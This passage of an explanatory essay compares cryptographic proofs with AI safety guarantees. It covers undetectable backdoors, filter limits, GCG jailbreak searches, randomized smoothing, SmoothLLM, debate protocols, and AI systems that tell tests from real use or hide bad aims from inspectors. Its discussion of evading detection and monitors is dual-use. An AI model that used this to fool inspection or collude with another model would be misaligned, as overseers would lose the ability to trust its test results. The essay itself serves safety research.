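1. Pick a random direction b and ask the model for its values at x + b, x + 2b and x + 3b. Each of these points is uniformly random on its own, so all three values are right with probability at least 2/3.
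2. Multiply the first value by 3, subtract 3 times the second and add the third. For any quadratic function, this gives the value at x.
3. Repeat with new directions and take the most common result.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to data that nearly follow a linear function or a polynomial over the real numbers. As is typical in cryptography, its definition requires the cleaned-up answer to be almost indistinguishable from one that a simulator could produce without seeing the suspect model, so the attacker can have almost no influence on the answer. The procedure must also use far fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the customer might as well train one.

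Nobody knows whether this could work for language, because a sentence has no obvious equivalent of adding r and subtracting it again. Recent research has found that a language model's predictions after one text are roughly a weighted sum of its predictions after several unrelated, even nonsensical, texts. Vaikuntanathan sees this as a hint that the approach could work, though it is still far from a defence.

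### Limits on certification

The assumptions that make encryption possible also limit what an inspector can learn about a model. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in any classification model, and no efficient test of the model's answers will detect it. Researchers have shown that, in some restricted types of classifier, such backdoors can also stay hidden from someone who can fully inspect the model's internals. Whether this is possible for classifiers in general is an open question.

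In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no external input filter with much less computing power than the model can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also proved that when harm is hard to judge, filtering outputs can be infeasible even for a filter that runs longer than the model.

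Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot achieve safety and that auditors need access to a model's internals. Their theorems support only the narrower claim that no external filter works for every possible model. A filter may still work well for a particular model, and one that stops most misuse is worth having even without a guarantee. The case for giving auditors access is strong, but the backdoor results suggest that access may not always be enough.

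Some theorists have responded by changing the defender's task. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), the defender only has to decide whether a given input triggers a backdoor, which is sometimes easier than deciding whether the model contains one. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, defence is faster than learning the function from scratch. But under cryptographic assumptions, there are kinds of function that no efficient defender can protect.

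Certification would be difficult even without cryptography. If a program can recognize bad outputs, deciding whether any input of a given length makes a model produce one is an NP problem, and it is NP-complete for neural networks in general. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method answers correctly for every model, though one might for most. One-way functions add to the difficulty because a malicious trainer can use them to hide backdoors in a model. A test that efficiently exposed every such backdoor would break the cryptography behind it, so some certification is infeasible if secure encryption exists.

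Certification could remain infeasible even if cryptography failed. In Impagliazzo's hypothetical world Algorithmica, where P = NP, there would be no public-key encryption, but an inspector could search all of a model's inputs efficiently. His Pessiland would have neither secure encryption nor a general method of certification.

These limits apply to an inspector who receives a finished model from someone they do not trust. A cooperative trainer can supply a cryptographic proof that they followed an agreed training procedure, which rules out tampering with the model afterwards. Alam and Saalmann note that such proofs are not yet practical for large models. The proofs also do not prevent a trainer from following the procedure on poisoned data.

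## What would a guarantee about an AI system have to assume?

Even a developer who trained a model honestly on clean data and let anyone inspect it would struggle to promise that no attacker can make it fail. Designers of encryption schemes can make that kind of promise because they have several things in place before they write a proof, few of which exist for a language model.

| What a guarantee needs | Encryption scheme | Language model |
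|---|---|---|
| A precise definition of failure | The attacker guesses which of two messages the ciphertext contains | Somebody has to judge whether an answer is harmful |
| A secret that the defender draws | A random key | No key, though some defences add fresh noise to each input |
| A reduction to a studied problem | An attack would also solve, say, a lattice problem | Nobody has found one for a whole model |
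| A setting that raises the attacker's cost | Key length | No proven equivalent |
| A public record of attack | Decades of work on a few fixed schemes | A few years of work on models that developers keep replacing |
| A way to repair a failure | A longer key or another algorithm | Retraining or filters, with no proof that the failure is gone |

In the two-message game, the challenger only has to compare the attacker's guess with a coin toss. Deciding whether an answer would help someone make a weapon takes judgement, so researchers often measure something easier. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports tests of whether models would explain how to make dangerous chemicals. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a fixed sentence or a keyword, such as "bleach" for chlorine gas. A keyword is an imperfect sign of harm because a safety warning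 could contain it and a harmful answer could leave it out.

A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a poor substitute for a key. Replacing them takes another training run, whereas a leaked key can be replaced instantly. All users also share the same weights, so a prompt that breaks the model for one person will probably work for others. Keeping the weights secret may not help much either. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a forbidden request. Strings found on models with public weights often work on models with private weights.

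The missing reduction also limits the evidence available for a guarantee. MIT's course quotes the cryptographer Silvio Micali's remark that "either way, science wins", because either a scheme is secure or its attacker has found a new algorithm for a problem that many people study. An attacker who tricks a language model has found only a prompt. Mathematicians who work on factoring for other reasons add to the evidence for RSA, but nobody outside AI would come across such a prompt by accident.

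### When the system is the adversary

Anyone writing a guarantee about an AI system that holds against a class of adversaries has to decide whether the system itself belongs to that class. Cipher designers don't face this question, because a cipher has no aims of its own. An AI system might be trying to get past inspection, because a malicious trainer may have planted a backdoor or training may have left the system with goals that it would pursue once nobody was checking.

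Clean test results lose much of their value if the system can tell a test from real use, because it can then behave well in a million tests and fail on the first real task. The inspector also can't hide a key inside the system. Any secret has to be chosen after the system has committed to an answer. For example, a verifier can check a matrix product using random numbers that it picks only after receiving the product.

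The usual limit on the adversary's computing power is also hard to justify. Cryptographers can assume that no attacker performs 2^128 operations because honest users need only a tiny fraction of that. But AI developers want their system to be as capable as possible, and the people or programs inspecting it may be less capable than the system.

### How tests miss rare failures

Suppose that one in a million of the prompts users type makes a model fail. The probability that 10,000 random tests all miss the problem is (1 − 10^−6)^10,000, or about 99 percent. Ten million random tests would have a better than 99.99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Jones and colleagues point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day. At this failure rate, a billion prompts would produce about a thousand failures.

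A tester needs about three million tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million, by the same 3/T rule that applies to a cipher's years of survival. Somebody also has to judge every answer correctly.

Attackers who can check their progress need far fewer tries than those who sample at random. Suppose a harmful answer requires six steps in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance. Random sampling takes about a million complete answers to produce a harmful one. Someone who can recognize each step when it happens, and continue from there, needs about ten tries per step, or about 60 in all. The attack on the SIKE key exchange had the same advantage because it could check a secret walk roughly one step at a time. GCG also works gradually, keeping changes to its string that make a compliant answer more likely.

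Testers can use the same idea. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats failures with probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−9 as too rare for plain sampling, and breaks each probability into a product of larger ones that are easier to measure. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers and use the model's internal activity to repeatedly shift effort to the beginnings that seem most likely to end in failure. These methods give better estimates for the same computation, but they only find failures that the tester has thought to define.

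Jones and colleagues try to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. A prompt that a model normally refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, so they measure this probability for each prompt instead of recording a single pass or fail. If the probability is written as 10^−k, then k for the most dangerous prompt shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts gets a harmful answer with probability 10^−6 and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10^−4, so k has fallen by a third. It should then fall to about 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000, or a probability of about 1.7 percent.

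Their forecasts for the worst prompt came within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and were too low 34 percent of the time. The forecasts rely on the assumptions that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model. An attacker who adapts changes the distribution, so the trend may no longer hold.

A tester may also worry about kinds of failure that have not yet appeared. I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next test produces a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 10,000 sessions with a coding agent reveal 20 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the next session has about a 0.2 percent chance of producing a new kind. This estimate is meant for a fixed number of tests, but developers like to check results along the way and stop when the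 results seem good enough.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the chance of a new kind of failure that stays valid whenever the developer stops testing. The method is like betting before each test that no new kind of failure will appear, at odds that would be fair if the chance of one were, say, one in a thousand. If the gambler's money grows twentyfold, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the chance has fallen below one in a thousand. The basic theorem assumes that test inputs are independent draws from the distribution the system will face in use, and that someone can reliably recognize both a failure and a new kind of failure. An extension allows test inputs from a different distribution if the developer knows how the two differ, but the developer does not know this for an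 attacker's future prompts.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which returns a model's most common answer over many noisy copies of an input, needs much weaker assumptions. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a more general form of the radius formula given earlier:

*R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))*.

Here pA and pB are the shares of noisy copies that give the most common answer and the runner-up, and σ and Φ⁻¹ have the same meaning as before. If σ is 0.5, pA is 84 percent and pB is 2.3 percent, then R is about 0.75.

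The proof is based on the worst model consistent with these shares. The noisy copies form a bell-shaped cloud around the input, and the attacker can shift this cloud a short way. When there are two possible answers, the worst model gives the wrong answer everywhere beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Before the shift, a share pA of the cloud lies on the correct side, so the boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) from the centre. More than half of the cloud stays on the correct side until the shift reaches that distance. Every other model with the same shares withstands at least as large a shift, so the theorem needs no assumption about the model or the attacker's computing power.

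The size of a change to an image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all its numbers, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. According to Cohen and colleagues, a change of size 1 can alter one pixel by 255 levels, its full range, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, it alters each number by less than one level. By contrast, a sticker that alters 50 × 50 pixels by 100 levels makes a change of size 34, approximately.

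The radii that researchers can certify are still small. The table shows the share of images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, that a smoothed model classified correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. The 2019 results come from Cohen and colleagues, the January 2025 results from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, and the September 2025 results from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, whose method cleans each noisy copy with an image-generating model before classifying it.

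| Radius | 2019 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 64% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 51% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 33% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | Not reported | 29% |
| Images tested | 500 | 500 | 100 |

The figures in the last column come from only 100 images, so their margin of error is up to ten percentage points. The progress since 2019 is still clear.

### Noise in place of a key

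Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it from noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds and left at most a 0.1 percent chance of a wrong certificate. An attacker who knew the noise in advance could look for an image that gets a wrong certificate.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) assumes that the attacker knows everything about the model except the noise, which the system draws afresh for every input. This noise is the closest thing in machine learning to a cryptographic key, because the attacker has to act without knowing it. The noise also makes some of the error easy to reduce, since lowering the chance of a wrong certificate from 0.1 percent to 2^−40 takes only about four times as many samples.

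Even 2,000 runs per input, the number in their own comparison, would be too expensive for most uses of a large model. Their alternative is a cheap rule, such as approving an answer whenever the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on a collection of ordinary inputs so that, on average, for at most 5 percent of all future inputs an attacker changes the answer and the rule still approves it. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, it certifies 56 percent of images, compared with 70 percent for full smoothing, and the certificate takes one run of the model instead of 1,950. (Choosing the answer still takes 50.)

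The guarantee that takes less computation also assumes that the original input comes from the same distribution as the collection used to set the threshold. The attacker may alter that input in any way within the radius, but an attacker who can also choose the original could look for the 5 percent of cases where the rule fails. Full smoothing doesn't have this weakness because it gives a separate certificate for each input.

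### Is there an equivalent of key length?

Adding one bit to a key doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key, but adds almost no work for the user. With randomized smoothing, most of the burden of a stronger guarantee falls on the defender. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies give the same answer, the largest radius the system can certify is about 3.8σ. Certifying 5σ takes about 24 million copies, and 6σ takes about seven billion. The defender can use stronger noise instead, but this makes the model less accurate. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 cut ordinary accuracy from 67 to 44 percent.

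Bell-shaped noise can make a pixel slightly brighter, but *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that such noise has no clear meaning for text, whose words come from a fixed vocabulary. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers models that take both pictures and text, but certifies only the picture.

SmoothLLM, which Alexander Robey and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces noise with random changes to the characters of a prompt. It runs the model on several altered copies and takes a majority vote on whether the prompt is an attack. Changing a few characters usually disables attack strings like those from GCG. The original certificate depends on the assumption that changing at least k characters always disables them. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two small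 models and found that the share of successful attacks declines gradually as more characters are changed. For GCG attacks on Llama 2, they fitted this share with the formula 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, where k is the number of characters changed. Changing six characters brings the share below 5 percent, but by this formula no number of changes brings it below 1.3 percent.

They replaced the old assumption with a weaker one, that changing k characters disables an attack with at least a stated probability. Adding copies to the vote then works like lengthening a cryptographic key. Suppose an attack fails on each altered copy with 90 percent probability, independently of the others, and a tied vote counts as a failed attack. The attack succeeds about once in 6,800 tries with ten copies and about once in 1.4 million with 20. Going from ten copies to 20 doubles the defender's computation and cuts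 the attacker's chance of success by a factor of about 200.

But the 90 percent figure depends on the attack, which the attacker chooses. If an attacker finds wording that still works on 60 percent of altered copies, voting helps the attack, which then wins the vote 63 percent of the time with ten copies and 97 percent of the time with 100. In cryptography, by contrast, no choice by the attacker makes a longer key easier to guess. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR, an attack that rewrites requests in ordinary language, survives more changes than GCG.

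Another possible setting is the time a model spends reasoning before it answers. MIT's course cites a 2025 study by Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues, who found that many attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, with important exceptions. Nobody has proved how much extra work an attacker must do when a model reasons for a given time.

### What debate assumes

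Smoothing guarantees that an answer is stable, which is of little use if the answer is wrong. Debate is a way to check whether an answer is right when the question is too hard for a person. One AI system gives an answer and breaks its argument into smaller claims, another disputes them, and a person judges only a small claim at the end.

A dishonest debater can exploit the difficulty of factoring large numbers, which also protects RSA. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although a quick test shows that it isn't. She divides all smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which. If he challenges the wrong range, Alice wins. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has also come up in experiments with human debaters.

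Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probabilities fit together with his estimate for the main claim, and if not, in which direction he is wrong. She earns a reward in proportion to his error if she is right about the direction, and loses if she isn't.
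4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it until only a small claim is left for a person to judge.

If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it will be off by ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his error falls to about one point, so she gains very little by hiding the flaw.

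For an honest Alice to win, her argument also has to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that her conclusion changes must be at most ρ·ε, where ρ is a small number. Suppose she concludes that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. Errors would have to overturn a quarter of those positive studies to remove the majority, so ρ = 4. A conclusion that requires every one of ten subclaims to be true has ρ = 10. If all the arguments Alice can find for a true answer are too unstable, the protocol rejects the answer. The protection against a dishonest Alice does not depend on stability, so a failure of this assumption would make debate less useful without making it less safe.

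Other assumptions do affect safety. The person has to judge the final claim correctly, and training has to produce a Bob who plays nearly as well as the theorem allows. Bob also has to play against Alice rather than collude with her. MIT's course includes limits on collusion in its list of cryptographers' standard assumptions, and some protocols are secure without any hardness assumption as long as fewer than a third of the participants collude. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, showing that they won't collude requires an argument about their training.

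Bob may also need much more computing power than Alice, whereas in encryption honest users do far less work than the attacker. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe his effort as comparable to hers, but their bound grows with q·2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about ten billion for ten. An honest Alice's guaranteed reward also shrinks with every round. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, it is 1/4,096, and Bob has to keep his errors smaller than that. His work grows with the square of the precision, so this multiplies it by about 17 million.

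The guarantee also holds only on average over questions from a fixed distribution. Successful training makes Alice right on all but a small fraction of them, and Bob's work grows with the inverse square of that fraction. Training would barely penalize a system that answered honestly except on the one question in a million where a lie would do the most damage.

The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Three of the authors found the error and fixed it by defining stability using each subclaim's probability on its own. The theorem has therefore already needed the kind of checking that OCB2's proof did not get for 14 years.

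### World models and specifications

A proof about an AI system that acts in the world needs an accurate mathematical model of the world. Suppose the system takes ten actions a second, and at each step the model's prediction differs from reality with probability at most one in a million. Over an hour, or 36,000 steps, the chance of at least one such error can be as high as 3.6 percent. Even if the proof shows that the chance of harm in the model is 2^−40, the chance in reality may be about 3.6 percent.

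Accuracy on typical actions is not enough either, because a system that plans will look for the actions that score best in the model. Suppose it compares a million plans, and the model wrongly rates one in 100,000 as both safe and unusually profitable. The system will probably choose one of those ten plans. The proof therefore needs a bound on the model's error for every plan the system might choose, and comparing predictions with ordinary experience can't provide one.

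The specification, which defines the outcomes that count as harm, has the same weakness. A rule that a trading system may not lose more than $1,000 on any trade permits a million trades that lose $999 each. A limit on total losses would close that gap, but a capable system may find another. MIT's course describes the general problem as defining "doing what humans want" in a way that holds up when a system optimizes for it. Cryptographers also define failure by hand, and their definitions missed side channels, but a cipher does not search for such gaps as a capable AI system may.

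### Treating regularities as assumptions

Cryptographers would like to replace every assumption with a proof, but they work with unproved ones in the meantime. *A perspective on AI safety* suggests doing the same with patterns that researchers observe in large models, such as scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training. Researchers would state such a pattern as an explicit assumption, define the attacker and the goal, and derive a defence that works if the assumption is true. Others would then attack the assumption directly. If the defence failed, they could tell whether the algorithm or the assumption was at fault.

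Kumarappan and Mehrotra's certificate already has this form. Their assumption would also do well by Naor's standard that a false assumption should be easy to refute in public, since a critic only needs to publish an attack that still works after more character changes than the assumption allows. But being easy to test doesn't make an assumption likely to be true. A factoring algorithm that refuted RSA's assumption would be a major discovery, while making an attack string more robust is ordinary work for people who attack language models.

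The evidence for such an assumption may also not last. Factoring 2,048-bit numbers is equally hard whichever company's software uses them, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra's measurements apply to two models with seven billion parameters, and they caution that the formula may not hold for others. A developer who releases a new model has to measure the pattern again, and the new model has no record of withstanding attacks.

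*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) counts more than 400 papers on attacks and more than 200 on defences between 2023 and 2025. Most published defences against adversarial inputs have failed once attackers adapted to them. Most defences for language models, including training on human feedback, have no provable guarantee. Exact verification works only on small networks, though it may eventually be able to prove individual properties of large ones.

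### Repairing a failed guarantee

When an attack weakens a cipher, users can often lengthen the key or switch to a scheme that relies on a different assumption. The new scheme has its own proof, and the old attack normally doesn't work against it. A developer whose model fails on some prompt can block the prompt or train the model to refuse it, but doesn't learn how many similar prompts still cause failures. Retraining also changes the weights, so the developer has to rerun every earlier test and renew every certificate.

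Li and colleagues' method can account for some repairs. It can treat any failure that an existing fix would stop as old, so the bound applies to failures that the developer has not yet dealt with. The theorem requires that adding to the list of known failures never turns an old failure into a new one. A filter that stays in place can satisfy this condition, but retraining that brings back an earlier failure would violate it.

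A flaw in an AI system can be easier to repair than one in cryptography, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can change every copy within hours, while replacing a cryptographic algorithm across the internet takes years. The company can also see the prompts people send and may notice an attack in progress, whereas someone who decrypts recorded traffic leaves no trace. Neither advantage applies once a developer has published a model's weights, because people can keep running the flawed version themselves.

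An AI system is hardest to repair if it is the adversary. Training it on the failures that inspectors found may remove its bad aims, or may only teach it which behavior they can detect. Its test results would be clean in either case. Developers could have another model check its work, as a hybrid scheme adds a second cipher. But the second model would need to fail for different reasons, and two models trained on similar data by similar methods may have the same flaw.
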